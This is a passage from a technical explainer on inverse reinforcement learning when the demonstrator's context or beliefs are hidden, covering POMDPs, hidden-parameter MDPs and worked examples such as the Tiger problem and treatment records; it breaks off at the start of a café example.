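# Inferring an expert's preferences when the demonstrator's context is unknown: partially observable and hidden-parameter models

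## What is hidden from whom, and the models that represent it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means working out what someone wants from what they do. A learner, which may be a program or a human analyst, observes a demonstrator, often called the expert. The learner then searches for a reward function, a numerical score for situations and actions, that would explain the behaviour. Economists study the same problem as dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace how the two fields arrived at much the same mathematics. The largest published application they know of estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips.

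Preferences are harder to infer when the learner's record lacks something that influenced the demonstrator, such as a fact the demonstrator saw, a belief, or a current goal. "Context" here covers all of these. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük et al., 2026) gives a small medical example. Treatment A is best for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is best for the rest. The doctors check each patient's blood pressure and always choose accordingly, but the analyst's dataset lists the treatments and not the blood pressures.

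The analyst therefore sees patients who look alike on paper, a quarter of whom received A. Inferring anything from this takes a rule that connects preferences to choices. The usual one is the softmax choice model, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value Q:

P(a) = exp(Q(a)) / Σ_a′ exp(Q(a′)).

With two treatments, the ratio of the probability of choosing B to that of choosing A is exp(Q(B) − Q(A)). The observed ratio is 0.75/0.25 = 3, so Q(B) − Q(A) = ln 3, or about 1.10. On this reading, the doctors all prefer B by a modest margin and make a mistake with one patient in four.

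Suppose instead that the analyst's model includes an unrecorded variable that is low for 25% of patients and high for the rest, and that treatment A is right only when it is low. If the doctors never err, they choose A with probability 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.25, the same as before. (A softmax never reaches probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, but a value gap of 5 brings the error rate below 0.7%.) With one decision per patient, both models fit the data equally well, however many patients the dataset contains.

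The two models disagree once the mix of patients changes. At a second hospital, where 60% of patients have low blood pressure, the model without context still predicts that 25% will receive A, while the model with context predicts 60%. The resulting treatment advice differs even more. An assistant that maximises the context-free reward gives B to everybody, which is wrong for a quarter of the patients at the first hospital and 60% at the second. Benac and colleagues observe that the choice between the two readings depends on whether one already trusts the data collection or the doctors. They trust the doctors, and their method measures how much missing information would be needed to make the recorded decisions look optimal.

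### Rewards, policies and the meaning of randomness

The treatment example involves a single decision. Where actions also change what happens next, the standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a) for reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ, below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The next state depends only on the current state and action, which is the Markov property. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, written π(a | s) when it involves chance. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

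Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

Here V(s′) is the value of continuing from s′. For a perfect optimiser, V(s) is the highest Q(s, a) among the actions available in s. In Benac and colleagues' version of the softmax model, the demonstrator picks actions with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), and V(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)), a softened maximum.

IRL solves the reverse problem. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as taking an MDP without its reward function, together with a set of trajectories (recorded sequences of states and actions), and finding the reward function that best explains them. There is usually more than one answer. For example, a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. Their basic definition also assumes that the learner observes the trajectories perfectly. When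 the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed the problem in 1998, he also included measurements of the demonstrator's sensory inputs among the givens. Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, quote his formulation and note that most later algorithms instead assume the demonstrator sees the true state of the world.

That assumption makes varied behaviour hard to explain. As Rawat and Rust point out, an MDP generally has one best action in each state, so an optimal demonstrator should act the same way every time it is in a given state, but real people do not. The softmax model can treat the variation as error. Economists more often attribute it to the analyst's ignorance. On their account, the demonstrator always responds the same way to the same facts, but the analyst sees only some of those facts. If the unseen facts add a random shock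 to the reward of each action, and the shocks follow the extreme value distribution (a bell-like curve), the resulting choice probabilities are exactly those of the softmax.

So the same formula, with the same ln 3, can describe careless doctors or well-informed ones. The economists' reading treats the doctors as making no errors, but it does not correct the forecast. The standard version draws fresh shocks for each decision from one fixed distribution, so the model still predicts 25% at the hospital where 60% of patients need A. It cannot represent a factor whose frequency differs between hospitals, or one that stays the same throughout a patient's stay.

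### When the acting agent cannot see the state

A partially observable MDP (POMDP) drops the assumption that the acting agent knows the state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give the standard form. It keeps the parts of an MDP and adds a set of observations, with probabilities O(o | s′, a) for observing o when action a has led to state s′. Since the agent cannot act on the state, it acts on a belief b, a probability distribution over states. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

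b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a).

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action, the factor O weights it by how likely the observation is in that state, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. The belief contains all the information from the agent's past that bears on the present state, so a policy can be a function of the belief alone, π(a | b).

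Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with four squares in a row, the third of which is the goal. The other three look identical to the agent. It can move east or west, but each move goes the wrong way with probability 0.1, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. The agent starts by believing that squares 1, 2 and 4 are equally likely, moves east, and does not find the goal. It now assigns them probabilities of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After it moves east again without finding the goal, the probabilities become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, which gives it good reason to move west.

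Suppose the agent starts in square 4, right beside the goal, and a learner watching from above can see the squares. The learner sees the agent move east, away from the goal and into a wall. The move was sensible because the agent did not know where it had started, and the goal lies to the east of two of the three possible starting squares. A policy over beliefs can explain the move this way, but an MDP over squares can explain it only by assuming that the agent does not want the goal or chooses badly.

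POMDPs also explain actions whose only benefit is information. Kaelbling and colleagues do not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information about it. Stopping to ask for directions, for example, takes time but leads to better decisions afterward. A learner fitting an MDP to a doctor who orders many tests would have to infer that the doctor likes ordering them.

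### When the hidden thing stays put

Blood pressure in the treatment example is simpler than the hidden state of a POMDP, because it does not change between decisions. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, modeled situations of this kind, such as an agent swinging bats of different lengths or driving cars that handle slightly differently. Their hidden-parameter MDP (HiP-MDP) is a family of MDPs indexed by a parameter θ, which is drawn from a distribution P_Θ at the start of each episode and stays fixed until the episode ends. The transition probabilities are T(s′ | s, a, θ).

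Formally this is a POMDP in which θ is the hidden state, with two restrictions. Given θ, each episode is an ordinary MDP, so someone who knew the length of the bat would need neither memory nor beliefs. And because θ does not move, the belief update loses its prediction step. It shrinks to

b′(θ) ∝ T(s′ | s, a, θ) b(θ),

so that each transition the agent witnesses multiplies the probability of every candidate θ by how well that candidate predicted it. A few swings can be enough to tell a long bat from a short one.

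In the original model, the parameter affects only the dynamics. The agent's goal is always to swing the bat, and R(s, a) is the same in every episode. This suits a robot but is too narrow for preference inference, where the missing context may change what is worth doing. *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs* (Perez and colleagues, 2020) lets hidden parameters affect the reward as well. Its example is a robot arm with an unknown payload, which changes how the arm moves, and an unknown target position, which changes what counts as success. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) loosens the requirement that the parameter stay fixed, using the name HiP-MDP for a model whose parameter can drift during an episode. The name therefore does not specify whether θ affects transitions, rewards or both, or how long it stays fixed.

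*Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) defines a closely related model, the contextual MDP, which assigns each context c an MDP with its own transitions and rewards over a shared set of states and actions. The context could instead be included in the state, but the enlarged state space would split into disconnected parts because no transition leads from one context to another. The definition leaves open whether anyone can observe c. A website may know a visitor's age and device and fit a model to each group; otherwise, it may have to infer them from the pages the visitor opens. Hallak and colleagues study the case where the context must be inferred, and they assume no probability distribution over contexts, whereas a HiP-MDP includes the prior P_Θ. *Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* (2025) also notes that the hidden-parameter family has a single transition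 function that takes θ as an extra input. Experience with long and short bats can therefore inform predictions about a medium-length bat, which separate models for each context would not allow.

Whether the learner can see the context matters a great deal for IRL. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019) learn from demonstrations how the reward depends on a context, and apply the method to records of physicians treating sepsis. Their learner is given the context of each demonstration, so it can attribute differences in behaviour to the context. The equivalent in the treatment example would be a dataset with the blood-pressure column restored.

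HiP-MDPs come from control engineering, where they model an agent that must act while something is hidden from it. In preference inference, the information is often hidden only from the analyst. The doctors, for example, know the blood pressure when they choose a treatment. *Sequential Decision Making with Expert Demonstrations under Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2024) explicitly assumes that the demonstrators know the context, such as a student's learning style, and that the learner does not. The learner should therefore invert π(a | s, θ), the policy of someone who knows θ, rather than the HiP-MDP agent's policy π(a | s, b), which depends on a belief b about θ that the agent is still updating.

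A learner who confuses the two will infer the wrong preferences. Doctors who could not measure blood pressure might reasonably start every patient on B, watch the response, and switch some of them to A. Doctors who can measure it give A to the right patients from the start. If the learner mistakes the second group for the first, it will see a quarter of the patients start on A, apparently before the doctors had any evidence for it, and can explain this only as carelessness or a fondness for A.

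### Four cases and their signs in the data

Two surveys, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) and Arora and Doshi's, distinguish problems where the learner has an imperfect view of the demonstration from problems where the demonstrator has an imperfect view of the world. For inferring preferences, it helps to divide these problems further, into four cases. Each case has its own likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the observed actions. In the formulas, π(a | · ; R) is the softmax policy of a demonstrator with reward R, and Πₜ multiplies over time steps.

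Take a demonstrator who sees only part of the state, and a learner who knows what the demonstrator saw. The learner can compute every belief with the update rule, and the likelihood is

P(actions | R) = Πₜ π(aₜ | bₜ; R).

Choi and Kim study this setting, with a learner who has either the demonstrator's complete policy or a record of actions and observations. The sign of this setting is that the demonstrator's behavior depends on history. Demonstrators act differently in the same state depending on what they learned earlier, and they take extra steps to look, ask or test before committing.

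More often the learner does not know what the demonstrator believed, and the beliefs may be false. They then join the reward among the unknowns, and the learner has to sum over the possible sequences of beliefs:

P(actions | R) = Σ_b Πₜ P(bₜ | bₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) π(aₜ | bₜ; R).

The first factor is the probability that one belief follows another, given what the demonstrator might have seen in between. At the first step it is the learner's guess about the starting belief. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) and *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) infer goals and beliefs together by inverting models of this form. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) allows the demonstrator to be wrong about the task itself, acting optimally for an internal model that differs from the real task.

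Errors that are all biased in the same direction and stop after a revealing observation suggest a false belief that was then corrected. For example, someone might walk straight to an empty cupboard, open it, and then go straight to another one. Softmax errors, by contrast, are spread over the alternatives and continue at the same rate whatever the demonstrator learns.

The treatment example belongs to the case in which the demonstrator knew something that the record omits. Write xₜ for the recorded part of the state and z for the missing context, fixed through the episode. The likelihood is

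P(actions | x, R) = Σ_z P(z) Πₜ π(aₜ | xₜ, z; R).

If z also affects how the recorded state develops, each step gains a factor T(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, aₜ, z), and the outcomes also give evidence about z. Benac and colleagues note that the basic sign of a hidden z is different actions in identical recorded situations. No policy that depends on the record alone can match both actions. Random error produces the same pattern, but comparing decisions within each episode distinguishes the two. Suppose each patient receives two treatment decisions. If the doctors err at random a quarter of the time, the two decisions agree for 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of patients. If the doctors follow an unrecorded blood pressure that does not change, the two decisions agree for every patient.

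Benac and colleagues use a single fixed z per trajectory even when the missing information changes over time, because z can encode the whole sequence of missing values. But a z that rich can also encode the demonstrator's entire sequence of actions, and a model that contains it will fit any behaviour.

Omitted knowledge does more damage when it affects both the choice of an action and its result, which makes it a hidden confounder. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which the car in front of a human driver slows down. The slowing affects both what the driver does and the distance left between the two cars, but the data do not show it. Standard IRL produces a policy from these data that earns half the human driver's reward.

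That leaves the goal itself. Every IRL problem has an unknown reward, but usually the learner assumes there is just one. The goal becomes context when it differs between episodes and nothing in the record labels it:

P(actions) = Σ_g P(g) Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ; R_g).

Arora and Doshi call this multi-task IRL. The learner has to decide which trajectories belong together while estimating a reward for each group, sometimes without knowing how many groups there are. In typical data, trajectories start from the same point and head efficiently towards different ends, so no single reward fits them all. Goals may also change partway through a trajectory. The *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) assigns the demonstrator a hidden intention at every time step, so the sum runs over sequences of goals. In that model, the demonstrator's perceptions may influence the switches, so an abrupt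 change of goal can be hard to distinguish from a change of belief.

The sums over z and over g have the same form, and the treatment records show how easily one can be mistaken for the other. The 25% rate of A could also arise regardless of blood pressure, if a quarter of the doctors favour A for everyone and the others favour B for everyone. Repeated decisions for one patient would then agree too, provided the same doctor made them. At the second hospital, the rate of A would depend on which doctors work there, whatever the patients' blood pressure. A column identifying the doctor would distinguish the two explanations, because each doctor prescribes both treatments under the blood-pressure explanation but only one under the other.

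Real records also contain influences that nobody saw at the time. Benac and colleagues take care to separate these from missing observations, and Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, build a model with room for both. In their example, airline staff set profit margins in the light of seasonal patterns and outside events, none of which the dataset includes. The prices that customers pay also move with operating costs, which the staff did not know when they set the margins. The recorded action is therefore

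aₜ = π_E(sₜ, uₜ) + εₜ,

where π_E is the experts' policy, uₜ is what they knew, and εₜ is the effect of the costs. Only the part that runs through π_E reflects anyone's preferences. A learner who treats all unexplained variation as expert knowledge will read intentions into the operating costs, and one who treats all of it as noise will miss the seasons. In a toy pricing environment modelled on the example, Shao and colleagues found that imitation algorithms which did not distinguish uₜ from εₜ failed to reproduce the experts' policy.

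## Inferring a reward from a demonstrator who sees only part of the state

When the demonstrator sees only part of the state but the learner knows what the demonstrator saw, IRL keeps much of its usual form. In Choi and Kim's formulation, the learner knows the whole POMDP, including the starting belief but not the reward, and has either the expert's complete policy or a record of its actions and observations. The learner must find a reward function that makes the expert's policy optimal. A complete policy is sometimes available. For example, the designers of a spoken dialogue system may have written its policy by hand without working out how they weigh a failed conversation against one more clarifying question.

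Choi and Kim's smallest test case is the Tiger problem, a standard POMDP example. An agent stands in front of two doors, one hiding a prize and the other a tiger. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger door gives a reward of −100. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and correctly identifies the tiger's side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the game restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

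### Rebuilding the expert's beliefs

The agent begins with a belief of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left. If it hears the tiger on the left, Bayes' rule gives

0.5 × 0.85 / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.85,

and a second signal from the left raises the belief to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.97. Two signals that disagree cancel out. The expected payoff from opening the right-hand door changes accordingly:

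- with no signal, 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45;
- after one signal from the left, 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5;
- after two, 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 100 ≈ 6.7.

With Choi and Kim's discount factor of 0.75, the best policy is to listen until one side has two more signals than the other, then open the door on the side with fewer.

A learner can repeat these calculations from the record. If the expert listened twice, heard the tiger on the left both times and then opened the right-hand door, its belief that the tiger was on the left went from 0.5 to 0.85 to 0.97. The update uses only the starting belief and the transition and observation probabilities, so the learner can rebuild the beliefs before it knows anything about the reward.

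This makes the rest of the problem much easier. The reward for taking action a at belief b is an average over states, R(b, a) = Σ_s b(s) R(s, a). Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s, a) = α·φ(s, a), where only the weights α are unknown. Then

R(b, a) = α·φ(b, a), with φ(b, a) = Σ_s b(s) φ(s, a).

In the Tiger problem, write ℓ for the reward of listening, g for the prize and t for the tiger. The discounted return of the episode above is

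ℓ + 0.75ℓ + 0.75² × (0.97g + 0.03t) ≈ 1.75ℓ + 0.55g + 0.02t,

which is linear in the three unknowns. What was really behind the door does not enter the formula, so an expert who makes a sound decision and meets the tiger anyway gets the same credit as one who finds the prize.

Suppose a learner skips this step and assumes that the expert could see the tiger's position, which is in the learner's record. The expert listens about 2.7 times per game on average and finds the prize in 97% of games, so it listens about 2.77 times for every prize it takes. A softmax model therefore puts the value of listening ln 2.77 ≈ 1.02 above the value of taking the prize. Because the two doors are symmetric, future value is the same after either action, so the learner attributes the whole difference to the immediate reward. By the same reasoning, it infers that meeting the tiger is only ln 32 ≈ 3.5 worse than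 finding the prize. The true reward for listening is 11 lower than for finding the prize, and the true reward for meeting the tiger is 110 lower. An assistant that maximised the inferred reward would keep listening and never open a door.

### Comparing the expert's policy with its rivals

If the learner has the expert's policy, Choi and Kim represent it as a finite-state controller. This is a graph in which each node carries an action, and each possible observation leads to a next node. The Tiger expert needs five nodes: one for the start, one for each side leading by a single signal, and one for opening each door. The value of being at node n when the state is s satisfies

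V(n, s) = R(s, aₙ) + γ Σ_{s′,o} T(s′ | s, aₙ) O(o | s′, aₙ) V(nₒ, s′),

where aₙ is the node's action and nₒ is the node that follows observation o. At belief b, the value is V(n, b) = Σ_s b(s) V(n, s). For a fixed controller these equations are linear in R. "The expert does at least as well as this rival at this belief" is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards.

An MDP with finitely many states and actions has finitely many such policies to compare. A POMDP has infinitely many, because a controller can have any number of nodes. The comparison should also hold at infinitely many beliefs. Choi and Kim check it only at beliefs the expert can reach, and they generate a limited set of alternative policies in one of three ways.

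The most direct way to construct a rival policy is to deviate from the expert's policy once. At one node of the expert's controller, the rival may take any action and move to any node in response to each observation. It then returns to the expert's policy. With |A| actions, |N| nodes and |Z| observations, this gives |N| × |A| × |N|^|Z| rivals, or 5 × 3 × 5² = 375 for the Tiger problem.

A dynamic-programming update removes the first factor. It builds every possible new starting node by combining an action with an existing successor node for each observation. Eric Hansen proved in 1998 that if a controller is not optimal, this update produces a controller that is at least as good at every belief and better at some. Comparing the expert's nodes with the |A| × |N|^|Z| new ones is therefore enough, and the Tiger problem has 75 of these.

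Both counts explode when there are many observations, because |Z| is an exponent. The witness theorem, from Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra's work on solving POMDPs, avoids this. A node is useful if it beats all the others at some belief. The theorem implies that if a set of useful nodes for some action is incomplete, the learner can find an improvement by taking a node already in the set and changing its successor for a single observation. There are at most |N|² × |Z| such changes when the expert uses every action. (For an action that the expert never uses, there is no node to modify, and the method falls back on the dynamic-programming update.)

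| Problem | Observations | One-step deviations | Dynamic-programming update | Witness theorem | Loss under the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 2 | 375 | 75 | 39 | 0 |
| Heaven/Hell | 11 | 4.63 × 10¹⁵ | 2.57 × 10¹⁴ | 3,260 | 0 |
| Rock Sample | 2 | 32,768 | 2,048 | 634 | 13.42 |

Only the witness method could handle Heaven/Hell, and it took 6.2 seconds. The last column compares the expert's policy with the best policy for the learned reward, measuring both under the true reward.

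Two of the Tiger rivals show what the inequalities look like. One opens a door after a single signal, and the other listens a third time when one side already leads by two. The expert's policy beats both of them when

0.752g + 0.248t ≤ ℓ ≤ 0.937g + 0.063t.

If the reward is 10 for the prize and −100 for the tiger, the reward for listening, ℓ, can be anything from about −17.3 to 3.04. The expert's behaviour therefore fits both strongly disliking listening and mildly enjoying it. As always in IRL, a reward of zero everywhere fits too.

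To pick one reward from this range, Choi and Kim use a linear program. It maximises

Σ (value of the expert's policy − value of the rival) − λ Σ_{s,a} |R(s, a)|,

subject to all the inequalities and a cap on the size of any single reward. The first sum runs over the rivals and the reachable beliefs, and favours rewards under which the expert's policy wins clearly. The second favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere, to a degree set by λ. They took this preference from Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's earlier method for MDPs. It is a rule of thumb for choosing among rewards that fit, and the demonstrations provide no evidence for it.

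### Rewards that fit and rewards that are right

Comparing a learned reward with the true one number by number can be misleading. Choi and Kim show this with three rewards for the Tiger problem. R* is the true reward, R₁ is the one their method learned (after a rescaling that does not change the best policy), and R₂ is one they made up for the comparison.

| Reward | Listening | Prize | Tiger | Distance from R* | True value of its best policy |
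|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R* | −1 | 10 | −100 | 0 | 1.93 |
| R₁ | −1 | 5.68 | −100 | 6.10 | 1.93 |
| R₂ | 3.05 | 10 | −100 | 5.73 | 1.02 |

R₂ is closer to the true reward than R₁ but leads to worse behaviour. By the inequalities, a third listen becomes worthwhile with these payoffs once ℓ exceeds 3.04, and R₂ sets ℓ at 3.05. R₁ cuts the prize almost in half but doesn't change the policy, though only just, since 5.68 is about the smallest prize for which two signals are still enough. A change in the reward affects the policy only if it crosses one of these boundaries, and the distance between the rewards doesn't show whether it does. Choi and Kim therefore evaluate a learned reward by solving for its best policy and measuring how well that policy does under the true reward.

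A learner can score perfectly on this test without finding what the expert wants, as the Heaven/Hell problem shows. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching heaven and −1 for reaching hell, but it doesn't know which of two positions is which until it visits a priest elsewhere on the map. The learned reward reproduced the expert's policy without any loss, but it did so by assigning 1 to moves along the expert's route, first to the priest and then to heaven. The POMDP was meant to explain the visit to the priest by the information the agent gains there. A reward of this kind can make the visit attractive for its own sake, so an agent that already knew the way to heaven might still make the detour.

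In Rock Sample, a rover drives around a small grid with three rocks. It gains 10 for sampling a good rock and loses 10 for a bad one, and it can check the rocks from a distance with a noisy sensor. Under the learned reward, the solver found no policy better than the expert's, but it returned a different policy that did equally well. Under the true reward, that policy's value was 13.42 lower than the expert's, which was 21.11. Choi and Kim attribute the failure to the rule for choosing among rewards, and suggest replacing it with a probabilistic method that favours rewards under which the observed actions are likely.

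### Learning from a record of behaviour

More often the learner has only a record of what the expert did and observed. Choi and Kim use this record to rebuild the expert's beliefs, then search for the reward iteratively. The learner starts with an arbitrary policy. It looks for weights α under which the expert's average return exceeds that of every policy found so far, and solves the POMDP for the reward with those weights. If the resulting policy does about as well as the expert, the learner stops. Otherwise it adds the policy to the list and looks for new weights. Early guesses at the weights can be very bad, but each one rules out some of the possible rewards.

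They tried three versions. The first compares the values of policies, at every belief that occurs in the record. The second compares feature expectations, the discounted totals of each feature that a policy accumulates on average:

μ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(bₜ, aₜ)].

A policy's value is α·μ(π), the dot product of the reward weights and the policy's feature expectations, so two policies with nearly the same feature expectations have similar values for any weights of limited size. Comparing values directly is riskier, because weights far from the true ones can produce almost the same values. The third method approximates the second and takes less computation.

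With 2,000 recorded trajectories for each problem, the two feature-based versions matched the expert in every problem except Rock Sample. The value-based version reached 1.79 in the Tiger problem, against the expert's 1.93. In Heaven/Hell, it reached 5.70 against the expert's 8.64 with one set of features, even though that set could represent the true reward exactly.

In Rock Sample, performance depended heavily on the choice of features. The learner did well when the features already identified what the expert might care about and it only had to estimate how much each one mattered. With 11 features that matched the structure of the true reward, all three versions scored within about 1.1 of the expert's 21.11. With 1,024 features, one for nearly every combination of state and action, the feature-based versions scored 17.83 and 19.05, and the version based on values scored −26.42.

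The loop is also slow. On average it spent about 79% of its time solving POMDPs for guesses it later discarded, and the value-based version took more than eight hours on the 1,024-feature problem. Faster computers help only up to a point because, as Arora and Doshi note, solving a POMDP exactly is PSPACE-hard, and no efficient algorithm is known for such problems. Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales*, handled POMDPs with tens of thousands of states by giving the learner a description of the task in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "reach the goal and never enter this area". This reduces the data the learner needs, but someone has to state part of the expert's goal in advance.

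### Learning about the environment from the same expert

So far the learner has known how accurate listening is. Makino and Takeuchi (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning for Model Parameters of Partially Observable Environments*, drop that requirement. They assume that the expert knows the true model and follows a softmax policy for it, so the expert's choices are evidence about the environment. If listening were only 70% accurate, two signals pointing to the same door would give a belief of about 0.84 that the tiger is there, and opening the other door would be worth about −7. Seeing an expert open a door after two signals therefore suggests that the signals are more reliable than that, or that the penalty for meeting the tiger is mild.

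To separate these explanations, Makino and Takeuchi combine two kinds of evidence. For unknown parameters θ, the likelihood is

P(record | θ) = Πₜ π(aₜ | bₜ; θ) × Πₜ P(oₜ | bₜ, aₜ; θ).

The second product depends only on how the environment responded, and any method for fitting a hidden-state model can use it. The first product comes from the expert's choices and depends on the parameters through both the expert's beliefs and the best response to those beliefs, so the learner has to solve a new POMDP for each candidate θ.

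Makino and Takeuchi tested this on a Tiger problem with four unknowns: how often the tiger is on the left, how accurate listening is on each side, and the penalty for opening the tiger's door. Each learner received 100 steps of demonstration, or about 22 games. Methods that used only the environment's responses had typical errors of 0.15 to 0.24 in their estimates of listening accuracy. Adding the expert's choices reduced these errors to 0.05 or 0.06. The learner's initial guess for the penalty was 50, and the true value was 100. Its two estimators averaged about 86 and 82. Policies based on these estimates had average rewards of 1.04 and 1.09 per step, close to the expert's 1.15. Policies based on the responses alone averaged −8.58 and −0.13, but those methods could not learn the penalty.

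A larger test involved a ticket-selling dialogue system with 192 hidden states and 15 unknown parameters. Policies learned using the expert's choices were again significantly better than those learned from the responses alone, but this time they fell short of the expert's. Makino and Takeuchi suspect that their 40-second limit on solving each candidate POMDP caused the shortfall.

Economists reached a similar likelihood by extending dynamic discrete choice to decision-makers who act on beliefs (Chang, Garcia and colleagues, 2020, *Structural Estimation of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*). In their model, the analyst and the decision-maker see the same observations, but the decision-maker also sees the private reward shocks that lead to the softmax. Their algorithm first fits the hidden dynamics to the observations and rebuilds the beliefs, then looks for the reward that makes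 the actions most likely. Unlike Makino and Takeuchi's method, it does not use the expert's choices to learn about the environment.

Chang and colleagues also worked out when unlimited data would determine the reward. The analyst must know the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and the reward of one reference action in every state, as in an ordinary MDP. Because part of the state is hidden, the analyst must also know the number of hidden states and the starting belief. The starting belief matters less as the record grows, because each observation brings different starting beliefs closer together. In their simulations, the initial error faded within a few periods.

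The application uses a well-known set of records on when a bus company replaced its engines. An engine is in either good or bad condition, which nobody observes directly, but monthly mileage gives some evidence of it. In simulated data for 3,000 buses, the method recovered the true parameters almost exactly, while an MDP based on mileage alone fitted 12.9% worse in log-likelihood. On the real records, including the hidden condition raised the log-likelihood from −4,495 to −3,819, far more than the model's few extra parameters could gain by chance. It also changed the inferred costs. For a bus with 300,000 miles, the model estimated monthly maintenance at about $28 with the engine in good condition and $120 with it in bad condition.

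These are the costs as the decision-maker perceived them, provided that the decision-maker judged the engines only by mileage. A maintenance manager may also have listened to the engine or read an inspection report. The private shocks cannot represent such lasting knowledge about a particular bus, because they are drawn anew each month.

### What the learner has to know about the expert

The bus example shows the main limit of all these methods. The learner can reconstruct the expert's beliefs only if it has the expert's own observations and a correct model of how the expert learns from them. Even a small gap in the record can distort the inferred reward. Suppose one listening step is missing from every Tiger game, so the expert seems to open a door when one side leads by a single signal. The learner then reconstructs the expert's belief as 0.85 instead of 0.97. If it holds the listening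 penalty and the prize at their true values, it must infer that the penalty for opening the tiger's door is at most about 34, when the true penalty is 100.

*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* handles unrecorded observations by estimating the agent's beliefs together with the other unknowns. The newer *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) avoids reconstructing beliefs. It considers stopping problems, in which an agent gathers information and then commits to a final action, as in a single game of Tiger. The analyst must know the true state in each trial and see the agent in at least two environments that differ only in the rewards for the final actions. The analyst does not need the agent's observations or their accuracy, and never has to solve a POMDP.

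The method relies on two sets of linear inequalities. The first requires that, given how often each state goes with each final action, no other action would have been better on average. If the expert finds the prize 97% of the time, this shows only that it prefers the prize to the tiger. The second requires that the agent could not gain overall by swapping its ways of gathering information between environments. Suppose the expert waits for a two-signal lead in one version of the game and opens after one signal in another, so that it is right 97% and 85% of the time. Write d₁ and d₂ for the difference between prize and tiger in the two versions. Then

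0.97d₁ + 0.85d₂ ≥ 0.85d₁ + 0.97d₂,

which simplifies to d₁ ≥ d₂. More is at stake where the expert listens longer. This conclusion is sound and requires very little knowledge of the expert, but it is only a ranking. Krishnamurthy accordingly reports the whole set of rewards that satisfy the inequalities, which includes constant rewards unless the analyst adds a margin to exclude them.

Even a learner that has all the expert's observations can misjudge the expert's preferences if it wrongly assumes that the expert interprets those observations correctly. In *Explaining by Imitating*, Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2023) simulated a doctor who believes that a diagnostic test misses fewer cases than it does. After two negative results, the doctor feels about 90% sure that the patient is healthy and stops testing. A method that fits the test's true accuracy, and assumes that the doctor knows it,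 predicts the same decisions but infers that the doctor stops at about 70%. If declaring a patient healthy were a simple bet, a threshold of 90% would mean that the doctor considers a missed illness nine times as bad as a correct all-clear is good, while 70% would make it only 2.3 times as bad. The learner would therefore mistake the doctor's overconfidence in the test for less concern about missing an illness.

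Hüyük and colleagues used the observations and actions together to estimate the doctor's own way of updating beliefs, and this recovered the 90% threshold. Their method describes which beliefs lead to which actions and does not infer a reward. They considered using a reward instead, but found the calculation intractable when the belief update was also unknown.

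## Inferring goals and beliefs together when the demonstrator may be mistaken

The doctor in Hüyük and colleagues' simulation was wrong about a test, but the learner had the test results. Often the learner sees only what someone does, and has to infer both what the person wanted and what they believed.

The usual method is to guess both and see which guesses predict the behaviour. The learner lists candidate rewards R and candidate starting beliefs b₀ and gives each a prior probability. For every pair, it simulates a planner with that reward and belief and calculates how likely the planner would be to act as the demonstrator did. Bayes' rule then gives

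P(R, b₀ | actions) ∝ P(R) P(b₀) Πₜ π(aₜ | bₜ; R).

The later beliefs bₜ follow from b₀ and what the demonstrator has observed since. The learner can often work out these observations from the scene, for instance by tracing lines of sight. Otherwise it must also sum over the possible observations.

### A closed café

Suppose someone leaves the office for lunch. A bakery is one block to the left, and a café is three blocks to the right. The person walks to the café, finds it closed, and walks four blocks back to the bakery. Assume lunch at the person's favourite place is worth 10, lunch at the other is worth 4, skipping lunch is worth 0, and each block walked subtracts 1.

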